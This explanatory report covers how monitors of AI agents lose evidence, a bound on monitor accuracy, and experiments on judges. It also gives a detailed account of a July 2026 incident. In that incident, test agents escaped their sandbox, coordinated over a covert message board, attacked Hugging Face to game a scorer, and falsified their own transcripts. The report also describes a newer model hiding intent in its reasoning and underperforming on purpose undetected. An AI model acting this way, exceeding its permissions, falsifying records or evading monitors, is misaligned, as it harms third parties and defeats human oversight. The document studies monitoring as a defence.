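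A monitor that reads only a model's written reasoning will miss more if models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey therefore considers it increasingly urgent to improve, test and deploy monitors that read activations. A text description of activations can flag a session whose transcript looks harmless, but such descriptions contain false statements, so someone has to check the claim against other evidence.

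### Keeping the facts that a judge needs

One fix is to link each claim in a summary to the part of the record that supports it. Anthropic's usage summaries cite representative interactions, which reviewers can open. The monitor in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) groups an agent's actions by task and presents every action with the original evidence and its position in the session. In the upload example, a link to the command would show a reviewer the missing destination. But links can't help when a summary leaves out an action entirely, because there is no claim to link.

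Random checks of the original records can find such omissions if the checks include sessions that look harmless. When Anthropic's reviewers agreed that a usage summary indicated misuse, they read the cited prompts and a random sample of the user's other prompts. This protects users against a misleading summary, but reviewers would still miss a harmful user whose summary gave no cause for concern.

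If a summariser leaves out something important in 2% of sessions, comparing 150 random summaries with their originals gives about a 95% chance of finding at least one such case. Operators need to compare many more if the omissions occur mainly in harmful sessions, which may be one in several thousand. They can instead add harmful sessions of their own and check whether the summaries keep the evidence. Anthropic's quality check included sessions from its internal testers. Reading real users' unflagged sessions also intrudes on their privacy, which Sumers and colleagues give as one reason for using summaries.

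Facts that a summary must include can have their own fields. For an upload, these might be the file, the destination and the person who approved it. A program can copy the destination directly from the agent's command, so its inclusion doesn't depend on a language model. *Write Once, Check Many* uses a similar structured record, called a ledger, which describes a finished session once so that auditors can check the session against many policies. This saves a lot of reading, but if the ledger omits a fact, every audit that relies on the ledger will lack it too.

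Fields cover only the facts their designer thought to include, so Anthropic's open instruction to report anything harmful is still useful alongside them. Fields also make omissions visible. The judge can easily miss that a sentence leaves out the destination of an upload, but a blank "destination" field gives it a reason to open the original record or block the upload.

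## An experiment on how much a monitor can tell from what it is shown

When a judge approves a bad upload, the summary may have left out the destination, or the judge may have seen it and ignored it. It's hard to tell which happened without knowing how well a perfect judge could do with the same material. In September 2026, Xin Xu of Carnegie Mellon University published *The Oversight Gap*, which compares AI monitors with a limit that can be calculated exactly.

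### A leak that may or may not be visible

Xu's monitors guard an imaginary AI service that many customers share. A user asks the assistant for a personal detail, such as their delivery address, and the assistant gives one. The monitor reads this exchange and should block it if the detail belongs to another customer.

The test covers 40 kinds of detail, or fields, each with four equally plausible values. To make an undetectable leak, a program draws two of the four values at random, then randomly assigns one to the user and one to the other customer. A clean answer states the user's value, and a leak states the other customer's. Every value is equally likely in both cases, so a monitor that reads only the exchange cannot distinguish a leak from a clean answer better than chance.

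The program makes a detectable leak by taking the other customer's value from a different field, so the assistant might give the user's delivery address as "O+", a blood group. Xu varied the share of leaks that were detectable, $\lambda$, from 0 to 1.

### The ceiling on any judge

*Total variation distance* measures how different two groups of cases look to the monitor. The University of Washington's *Lecture 2* (2025) defines it as the largest gap between an event's probabilities under two distributions. Here, an event is any feature of the material, such as "the address is a blood group", or any combination of features, and the gap is the difference between how often it occurs in clean cases and in violations. The distance is 0 if the two groups look the same and 1 if they never look alike. In Xu's test it equals $\lambda$, because a value from the wrong field appears in that share of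 the leaks and in no clean answer.

*Balanced accuracy* is the average of the share of violations blocked and the share of clean cases approved, so guessing scores 50%. If $P_0$ is the distribution of what the monitor reads in clean cases and $P_1$ is the distribution in violations, then for any monitor

$$\text{balanced accuracy} \le \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{TV}(P_0, P_1)$$

The proof is short. Let $A$ be the set of everything the monitor would approve. It approves a share $P_0(A)$ of clean cases and blocks a share $1 - P_1(A)$ of violations, so its balanced accuracy is

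$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[P_0(A) + 1 - P_1(A)\big] = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[P_0(A) - P_1(A)\big]$$

The last bracket is the difference in how often one feature, being in $A$, occurs in the two groups. By definition, it can't exceed the total variation distance. A monitor that decides partly at random is a mixture of monitors with fixed rules, so it can't do better either. A monitor reaches the ceiling if it approves whatever is more common in clean cases and blocks whatever is more common in violations.

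### How a summary lowers the ceiling

Processing the material can't increase the distance. *Beyond Blackwell* (2026) calls this a "well-known fact", and *Indistinguishable Agents* (2026) gives a short proof that also covers processing with a random element. This is true because anyone with the original could write the summary and then apply the same test to it. The originals must therefore separate good cases from bad ones at least as well as any feature of the summaries does.

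Suppose the record of each upload in the earlier example shows its destination, and the destination alone separates the bad uploads from the good ones. The distance is then 1, and a perfect judge would make no mistakes. Now suppose a summariser randomly keeps the destination 40% of the time, and the summaries are otherwise identical for good and bad uploads. The distance falls to 0.4, and the ceiling on accuracy falls to $\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 0.4$, or 70%.

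A judge that approves every upload whose summary lacks a destination would catch 40% of the bad uploads and raise no false alarms. If it blocked all of these uploads instead, it would catch every bad one but also block 60% of the good ones. Both policies have a balanced accuracy of 70%, and a more capable model couldn't score higher. But if 10 of 1,000 uploads are bad, the second policy blocks 594 good ones, while the first blocks none.

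*Blind to What They Can Fix* (Cao, Deng and Kersting, 2026) gives a related form of the bound, in which recall can't exceed the false-positive rate plus the distance. An operator who can tolerate a false-positive rate of 1% could therefore catch at most 41% of the bad uploads.

The 70% ceiling depends on the summariser dropping destinations equally often in good and bad cases. If it always kept the accountants' address but often dropped unfamiliar ones, a missing destination would be evidence of a bad case, and the ceiling would be higher. The recall rule therefore gives only a rough limit for a converting first stage, while the distance gives an exact one.

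If the judge's material doesn't contain the decisive fact, the pipeline has to get it from somewhere else. *The Agent Knew* (2026) proves this for agents in two situations that look identical until the agent encounters some fact. Before that point, any monitor that reads only the agent's session does no better than chance at telling them apart, so a check must fetch the fact before it allows the action. Claude Code does this when it checks for unsaved work before a command that could discard it.

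### Nine models below the ceiling

Xu tested nine language models, from the small Llama-3.1-8B to GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. When no leak was detectable, all nine scored at chance, the best possible result. When every leak was detectable, their average balanced accuracy was only 60.9%, and the best model scored 70%. A 20-line program scored 100% by checking whether the value was on the list for the requested field.

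The models didn't have the program's list of valid values, but they hardly needed it to recognise that a blood group isn't an address. Xu ran a control to show what happens when judges lack such knowledge. In it, the leaked value was always a particular one from the correct field. The distance was again 1, because a judge who knew which value to look for could have caught every leak. But nothing about the value looked wrong, and the models averaged 49.8%. So even when the ceiling is 100%, an ordinary judge may lack the background knowledge to reach it.

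For seven of the models, Xu then added an instruction to check whether the value was the right kind for the field. The models' average rose from 58.9% to 83.8% when every leak was detectable, which closed 61% of the gap to the ceiling. When no leak was detectable, the average stayed at chance (50.3% before and 49.2% after), as the bound requires.

Much of the original shortfall may have come from the wording of the task. The models first had to judge whether the exchange was "safe to release", with no explanation of what a leak would look like. A model could have detected the blood group and treated it as a harmless software error. The added instruction included both the check and an explanation that a value of the wrong kind came from another customer. The models also had only 40 tokens for a verdict, which left almost no room to write out their reasoning. The 60.9% is better evidence that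 language models can fail to use good information when instructions are vague than that they are poor at spotting mismatches.

### Evidence with and without a rule

For the undetectable leaks, Xu tried giving the monitor more evidence, either by supplying the user's correct value from storage or by running the same request again with a different customer's data in the system. If the stated value changes between the two runs, the answer must depend on someone else's data.

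Xu tested each kind of evidence with and without an explicit rule for comparing the values. In the version with a rule but no extra evidence, the model had to imagine the second run. The average balanced accuracies were:

| Evidence | No rule | With rule |
|---|---|---|
| One exchange | 50.5% | 50.4% |
| Two runs of the same request | 65.8% | 90.0% |
| The correct value from storage (six models) | 68.2% | 100.0% |

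When the model imagined the second run, its imagined value matched the real one only 1.2% of the time, compared with 25% for a random guess among the four values. The model usually repeated the value it had already read.

The real evidence helped much more when the monitor also had the rule. Without the rule, one model scored 49% even though it was shown the correct value. Yang and colleagues found a similar interaction in their tests of coding agents, where tool results helped a checker only when the request stated what the agent was allowed to do.

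When Xu let the models answer "cannot verify" on undetectable leaks and the matching clean answers, they did so only 12.6% of the time. Llama-3.1-8B approved 98% of the leaks, and Claude Sonnet 4 blocked 81% of the clean answers. Operators may therefore be unable to rely on a judge to flag missing evidence.

### Narrow and broad comparisons

Real systems often word the same answer differently each time, so a monitor that compares two runs needs a rule for which differences matter. Xu tested a narrow view, which compared only the requested detail, and a broad view, which counted any difference. Some leaks occurred in a second detail that the answers mentioned in passing.

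| | Leaks in the requested detail caught | Leaks elsewhere caught | Clean answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow view | 99.7% | 1.4% | 0.9% |
| Broad view | 100.0% | 90.4% | 75.7% |

If one leak in ten occurs outside the requested detail, the narrow view would catch about 90% of all leaks and the broad view about 99%. But out of a million clean answers, the narrow view would flag about 9,000 and the broad view about 757,000. One model, GPT-4o, had results between the two because it didn't apply the broad rule literally. It flagged 6% of clean answers but caught only 40% of the leaks outside the requested detail.

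Xu also derived a formula for this trade-off. Divide the answer into parts, and suppose the monitor compares some of them and blocks if any differ. Let $P$ be the chance that a leak falls in one of the compared parts, and let $\beta$ be the chance that none of those parts changes for a harmless reason. The monitor approves a share $\beta$ of clean answers. It misses a leak only if the leak is in another part and nothing else changes, which has probability $(1-P)\beta$. Its balanced accuracy is therefore

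$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\beta + 1 - (1-P)\beta\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 + P\beta)$$

For example, suppose an answer has ten parts and the leak is equally likely to be in any of them. Each part also has a 20% chance of changing harmlessly. Comparing one part gives a balanced accuracy of 54%, comparing five gives 58%, and comparing all ten gives 55%. None of these is much use. If the chance of a harmless change falls to 1%, comparing all ten parts gives 95%.

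So reducing harmless variation can help far more than choosing the right number of parts. A monitor can reduce it by comparing facts, such as the address or the recipient, instead of wording. The structured summary fields described earlier would make this easier. But the formula assumes that the parts vary independently, which may not be true of real answers.

More runs make it less likely that a coincidence hides a leak. There are only four possible values, so different customers may have the same one, and then the leak doesn't show. All the values match a quarter of the time with two runs, but only one time in 64 with four. So when the monitor compared the stated value, balanced accuracy rose from 88.4% with two runs to 99.3% with four. Extra runs can't reveal a leak in a part that the monitor never compares.

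### How far the results extend

Most of the exchanges were synthetic and only two lines long, and the models are well behind current ones. Xu found no clear link between a model's general ability and its distance from the ceiling, but nine models are too few to rule out a moderate one. Adding one instruction had a large effect, which suggests that other wordings could change the results considerably.

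The pattern held in a test with a real bug that caused a server to deliver one customer's data to another. The monitors performed at chance when shown a single exchange. When shown two runs and the rule, they averaged 92.6% according to the main text and 91.1% according to the appendix, which describes a slightly different comparison.

Xu also tested *sycophancy*, in which a model's verdict on a claim follows the user's opinion. If the user is right and the model agrees, a single transcript can't show whether the model was honest or flattering, but a second run in which the user holds the opposite opinion can. With two runs and a rule, monitors averaged 83.9%, with individual scores from 50% to 100%. GPT-4o did worse with the rule (89%) than without it (99%). A method that works for one kind of misconduct therefore needs a new test before an operator uses it for another.

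Computer scientists call properties of this kind *hyperproperties*, because they concern a set of runs instead of a single one. Deliberately underperforming on a test may be another hyperproperty, since a poor answer looks the same whether or not the model could have done better, but Xu didn't test this. Rerunning a request is harder for an agent that sends emails or deletes files, because the operator needs an isolated copy of the system. A model that recognises the second run as a check may behave well only during that run.

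An early version of the benchmark had a bias in its pairs of values, which Xu had written by hand. Two leading language models had approved all 40 pairs as impossible to judge from one exchange, but in 25 of the 28 that could be put in order, the other customer's value was the larger, higher or later one. A monitor could beat chance by blocking large values, without any information about the user. After Xu switched to random assignment, three earlier findings no longer held. For example, the score of models given the correct value fell from 90% to 68.2%. The two reviewing models had judged each pair by whether it looked plausible, and Xu found the bias only by counting across pairs.

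### Newer monitors

More recent studies also find that judges overlook evidence they already have. *Claw-Eval* (2026) compared a Gemini 3 Flash judge with a grading system that also ran fixed checks on agents' tool calls. The judge read the full transcripts and the grading system's code, yet it missed 12 of the 27 safety violations that the system found. When the researchers added the complete audit logs, the judge missed the same 12 and raised two more false alarms. The comparison counts only violations the grading system found, so it can't show any that both missed.

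*What Did the Agent Actually Do?* traced the failures of three newer monitors, GPT-5.6 Luna, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. In two tasks, the monitors had to find requirements missing from a software project's documentation or places where the code didn't match it. In 69% to 81% of the failures on these tasks, the relevant evidence was in the monitor's input. In the rest, the pipeline either didn't select the right file or selected it but left out the relevant part. In a third task, based on decisions that real users later objected to, the evidence was present in every failure.

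The same study shows that processing the evidence can still help a real monitor, even though it can't raise the best accuracy possible. When the researchers grouped the evidence by task, the monitors recognised more of the decisions that users needed to know about in all nine comparisons, and false alarms fell in eight. On the task based on users' objections, GLM-5.3's catch rate rose from 46% to 54% and its false positive rate fell from 36% to 16%. Its balanced accuracy therefore rose from 55% to 69%, although each figure comes from only 100 cases.

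Cao and colleagues studied a different kind of monitor, the checks that AI agents write to detect failures in their own programs. Codex, running GPT-6.1 Sol, wrote programs for tasks such as playing video games and managing servers. When the researchers changed the environment so that the programs failed, the checks missed more than half of the failures in four of five domains. In the game Seaquest, adding relevant measurements from the program's records reduced the share of failures missed from 52% to 4%, while adding irrelevant ones reduced it only to 50%.

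In a separate test on Seaquest, Cao and colleagues told Codex that its checks were the only thing that would call it back to repair a failing program. The share of failures it missed fell from 69% to 6%. Three open models given the same explanation still missed 84% to 100%. Explaining a monitor's purpose can therefore greatly reduce misses, but only if the model can act on the explanation.

In *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) reach a related conclusion about monitors that read a model's written reasoning. They prove that the reasoning can contain information about the model's answer without helping anyone detect the misconduct the monitor is looking for. They expect most current failures to come from poor judgement by the monitor, because today's models have little ability to hide messages in their reasoning.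 If that ability grows, interpreting the reasoning could become the harder part.

### Patterns across many transcripts

Some misconduct, such as the click farm that Anthropic's hierarchical summaries can reveal, is visible only when a judge considers many sessions together. Xu, Stein and colleagues (2026) argue that a judge reading one transcript at a time cannot detect such patterns. They combined evidence from sets of 10 to 600 transcripts to look for misuse spread across sessions and for agents that exploit flaws in how their work is scored.

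The bound shows why combining sessions helps. Suppose a certain action appears in 10% of ordinary sessions and 20% of a misuser's sessions, and nothing else distinguishes them. The distance for one session is 0.1, so no judge that sees only one session can have a balanced accuracy above 55%. But a judge that reads 100 independent sessions from each user, and flags anyone with at least 15 that contain the action, has a balanced accuracy of about 92%. A first stage that sends the judge one session at a time loses this advantage, even if it copies every session perfectly.

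The same problem can occur within one long conversation. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), human reviewers found nine recurring faults in a batch of conversations with a live transaction agent, and the automated judge had caught two of them. Some faults were recognisable only from the whole conversation.

Showing the judge the whole log may not be enough, though. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) reports a small benchmark in which a judge that read sessions separately and one that read the whole log both lost about half their recall when threats were visible only across sessions. A judge that received at most 50 selected fragments lost less recall.

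## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of July 2026

In July 2026, several hundred AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to do this. Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July, but OpenAI didn't connect the intrusion with its own agents until 20 July.

Two detailed accounts appeared on 26 August. One is a technical report by OpenAI. The other, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), uses the agents’ transcripts to reconstruct what they did. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates advanced AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

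### The test and the message board

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must exploit a particular software flaw to retrieve a string of text called the flag. OpenAI wanted to measure the models' full ability, so it ran them without the classifiers that block dangerous hacking in its public products. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer without direct internet access. But the agents could install software through Artifactory, a package store on OpenAI's network, and Artifactory could reach the internet.

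The 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and many of these were probably impossible. Agents stuck on them looked for other ways to pass. They discovered that other agents could read what they wrote to Artifactory, and they used it as a message board. They also got Artifactory to send internet requests for them.

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flags. They wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained by cheating. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face hoped to learn how this scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the test did not include this check, so the calculated flag would have been enough.

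Wijk and colleagues count about 1,200 agents on the main message board between 8 and 13 July. These agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

On 10 July, one agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials on a public page and posted them on the board. Early the next morning, agents got a Hugging Face server to reveal confidential data, and that afternoon they ran their own commands on it. Less than 13 hours later they had administrator-level access to several groups of servers.

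### Who noticed first

Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected.

On 19 July, OpenAI's security software flagged unusual use of Artifactory's credentials. This time the agents were attacking OpenAI's own research systems. While investigating, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed on 20 July that it had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response, and that it had found an OpenAI server name in its investigation.

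An alert about a separate attack led OpenAI to identify its agents nine days after they first extracted data from Hugging Face. Hugging Face might have traced them anyway from the server name. OpenAI had received several earlier warnings about the same kind of behaviour.

### What happened to each warning sign

| Date | Warning sign | Response at the time | Where the warning failed |
|---|---|---|---|
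| May and June | Agents in training increasingly probed the systems around them | OpenAI found the trend in a review after the incident | Recorded, but the reports don't establish whether a monitor read it |
| Late May | Agents used a message board and reached the internet | An internal team saw this, but the behaviour continued | Flagged but not acted on |
| 26 June | Agents gave themselves administrator rights on Artifactory | Staff found the evidence on 5 July | Recorded, but the reports don't establish whether a monitor read it |
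| 27 June | Security software detected a port sweep, a search for network services to connect to | Staff traced it to ExploitGym and let the test continue | Flagged but not acted on |
| 5 July | An alert followed Artifactory's collapse under the agents' traffic | Staff rebuilt Artifactory, and testing resumed on 7 July | Flagged and partly acted on |
| 8–13 July | Agents reasoned in writing about cheating and attacking Hugging Face | OpenAI's monitors of written reasoning weren't running on these tests | Recorded but not shown to a monitor |
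| 8–13 July | Agents reached the internet through Artifactory | OpenAI reports no alert | Recorded, but either not shown or not flagged |
| 9–13 July | Agents falsified some records of their actions, and sandbox resets erased others | None possible from the missing records | Partly unrecorded |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced the intrusion | OpenAI asked about its own data | Shown but not flagged |
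| 19 July | Security software detected unusual use of Artifactory's credentials | Staff began stopping the tests five and a half hours later | Flagged and acted on |

The response to the warnings of 27 June and 5 July is hard to blame on a first stage. On 27 June, staff worked out that ExploitGym agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a route into the network, but the on-call staff then advised that there was no need to stop the test. On 5 July, according to OpenAI, the leaders handling the outage still didn't know about the message board or understand the significance of the agents' communication. The decisive fact didn't reach the people making the decision, much as a summary can leave out the destination of an upload.

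OpenAI doesn't explain why the on-call staff let the test continue. The commentary *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* complains that OpenAI's technical report contains essentially none of its employees' reasoning and almost none of the models'. Perhaps the alert looked normal for a hacking test, in which agents are supposed to search for weaknesses.

The repairs of 5 and 6 July closed the known security hole but did not change the agents' behaviour. OpenAI had trained the research model while agents were using the earlier message board, and the training had sometimes rewarded improvised communication. Testing resumed on 7 July. Agents had reached the internet again by 00:06 UTC on 8 July, and they had a new message board by that afternoon.

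The July evaluations are a much clearer case of a first-stage failure. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges that its monitors of written reasoning "did not run on the evaluations in this incident". It was already using these monitors on many training runs and on most of its internal coding work. OpenAI's choice of what to monitor worked like a first stage, and it selected none of these sessions, so improving the monitors themselves could not have helped.

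### Whether the monitors would have worked

OpenAI says its current monitoring system would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This is plausible because the agents were often explicit. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra."

But the test is easier than a new incident would be, because OpenAI had already used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitoring for this kind of behaviour. OpenAI also gives no false-positive rate. And a page would have helped only if someone had then stopped the test, and on 27 June the on-call staff had decided not to stop it.

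OpenAI's *Path to Astra* similarly concludes from retrospective tests that the safeguards on the company's public products would have prevented the incident. These safeguards include misuse classifiers, which OpenAI says would have flagged the agents' high-risk answers in ExploitGym. But ExploitGym tasks require working attacks, so the classifiers would presumably have flagged many honest attempts too, which is why OpenAI had switched them off.

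A monitor for this kind of test has to detect when an agent attacks something other than its assigned target. Codex's automatic reviewer, which checks actions that need special permission, seems better suited to this. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, it flagged most of the dangerous actions in every recorded session tested.

### One session or many

The agents' plan extended across hundreds of sessions. Wijk and colleagues found that one agent gave out about 10% of the assignments on the board while it was active. Of 30 agents they sampled at random, 9 had received work traceable to it. The agents also split their files into more than a million fragments, each of which would mean nothing to a monitor that read it alone.

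Some agents risked their own tasks to help the others. For example, an agent near the end of its budget might set up a program to report on the scorer and then submit its answer, although it would gain nothing from the report. This might look like an ordinary failed attempt to a monitor that had access only to the agent's actions. In *Further Developments About Internal AI Models Hacking Things*, thezvi quotes Hugging Face describing the intrusion as "thousands of small, automated decisions" spread across short-lived sandboxes.

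Even so, judging one session at a time doesn't explain why OpenAI missed the attack. The monitors that check written reasoning read no sessions from these tests, and the alerts of 27 June and 5 July came from software that watched shared systems. Many sessions also contained enough evidence on their own to raise an alarm, because the agents wrote openly about the board and about exceeding their task.

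The number of agents would also have helped a monitor that read each session separately. Suppose it caught only 1% of the sessions that took part in the attack, and its misses were independent. The chance that it would flag at least one of 700 sessions is

$$1 - 0.99^{700} \approx 99.9\%$$

A monitor's misses wouldn't really be independent, because most of the agents ran on the same model and shared their methods. But a monitor would have had hundreds of chances to catch this attack, so the response to the first alert would probably have mattered more than the monitor's recall. A single agent working quietly would be much harder to catch.

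A monitor that reads each session separately can also misjudge whether an agent had permission. OpenAI describes an agent that hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's system. Another agent then wrote "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent took this as authorisation and went ahead. A monitor needs the sender's identity to recognise that the message wasn't permission from a user.

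### Records that the agents had altered

The agents looked for ways to falsify their transcripts because they expected a scorer to read them. Wijk and colleagues found false tool records in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of their collection. Early versions of the falsification method only added text to a command's output. Later versions could make the transcript show one command while the computer ran another, an interpretation mismatch that the monitored agent creates itself.

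All the falsifications they found were small, obvious tests, such as a command that should have printed "REAL" but printed "SPOOFTEST". Setting up the method also left visible traces earlier in the transcript. A monitor that read the whole session could have detected the setup, but one that read only the later commands would have had to rely on a false record.

OpenAI says the manipulation it observed did not affect the logs its graders and monitors read. This is hard to reconcile with the 96 transcripts, which came from OpenAI. The monitors may use a different record, or OpenAI may not have counted these small tests. Until OpenAI explains the difference, an operator shouldn't assume that an agent's transcript is an accurate record of what the computer did.

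Sandbox resets also deleted recent entries from the agents' transcripts. Wijk and colleagues estimate that these resets erased the record of 3–4% of what the agents did after finding the board.

### The investigation's own first stage

The investigators also depended on a monitoring pipeline, and both of its stages made mistakes. They first worked with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. OpenAI later took about 300 messages that were clearly about the attack, looked for their authors in this set, and found only 25% of them.

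A broader search for any agent that had used the main board brought the collection to about 1,300 transcripts. Wijk and colleagues could then match 99 of 100 randomly chosen messages to an agent. They did not discover that agents had successfully falsified tool records until they had this larger set.

GPT-5.6 Sol judged the transcripts because they were far too long for people to read in six days. An early search for deception missed the falsified records. In another case, an agent submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under a misleading description, and GPT-5.6 Sol's account didn't make clear that this was deceptive. Wijk and colleagues also couldn't rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol misled them, because it had taken part in the attack.

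The investigators' agreement with OpenAI limited them to seven questions about the agents' behaviour between 26 June and 13 July, and almost all their evidence dates from 7 July or later. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of the safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs. The claim that current monitoring would have caught the attack therefore comes from OpenAI alone.

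OpenAI didn't pay for the investigation, but it provided about $400,000 worth of free model use and could remove non-public information from the report. The authors say they noted any important removals. Redwood Research has no findings that differ from METR's. Its post *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises the joint report and repeats its limitations.

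### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI now requires monitoring of written reasoning whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in training or evaluation. For models in the class of GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September, the requirement covers all internal use with tools. The monitors read the whole session, including the model's reasoning and actions. They look for signs of deception, attempts to get around security, and other misconduct.

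Under the new rules, OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of the monitor finding something concerning. The most serious alerts page people at any hour, and those people can stop the work. They are expected to pause it if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI is developing a way to end a test automatically when nobody responds.

On 19 July, the security alert came at 12:03 UTC. By 14:43, agents had stolen credentials and used them to read 956 of OpenAI's stored secrets, and by 15:59 they controlled one of the underlying machines. Staff began stopping the tests at 17:37. Under the new time limits, the pause would have come at about 13:03 if each step had taken the full 30 minutes.

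The new rule addresses the June failure more directly than wider monitoring does. On 27 June, staff knew what the agents were doing but had no rule that made stopping the test the default. The same mistake may still happen under the new rule, because someone who considers a port sweep normal in a hacking test could dismiss the alert as false. OpenAI is therefore also writing rules on which behaviours staff must escalate and who decides whether to stop a test.

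OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that a similar system also monitors all external use of GPT-6 Astra with tools, and that this takes significant computing power.

### A model that reveals less in its reasoning

The same overview reports that GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information there. When OpenAI pushed it to evade the monitors, it could underperform on tests without being detected, and it sometimes carried out sabotage undetected. OpenAI found no sign that the model hides messages in ordinary-looking text.

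OpenAI points out that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. But the system card, as quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, also reports a decrease on OpenAI's standard tests of how much the model's reasoning reveals about misbehaviour. The card calls this decrease "substantial", according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

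This makes some of Astra's favourable results harder to interpret, because a monitor that misses more misbehaviour also raises fewer flags. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI presents this as evidence of better alignment, and its other tests also suggest that Astra stays within its permissions more often. But if the monitor caught 80% of Sol's serious misbehaviour and only 40% of Astra's, Astra would receive half as many flags even if both models misbehaved equally often.

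Apollo Research also tested Astra. According to the news site Transformer, Apollo found that Astra more often recognised when it was being tested, and therefore concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way.

In July 2026, the monitors read none of the relevant sessions. Wider coverage fixes that gap. It would probably also catch a similar attack by Astra, even if the model wrote little about its intentions, because the monitor also has access to actions such as using a stolen password or contacting a forbidden server. This assumes that the record of those actions is accurate.

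Deliberate underperformance is different because a poor answer doesn't show that it was deliberate. Transformer quotes OpenAI as writing that if Astra tried this covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it". Monitoring every session doesn't help if none of them contains the evidence, and OpenAI says it needs ways to audit a model beyond reading its reasoning.
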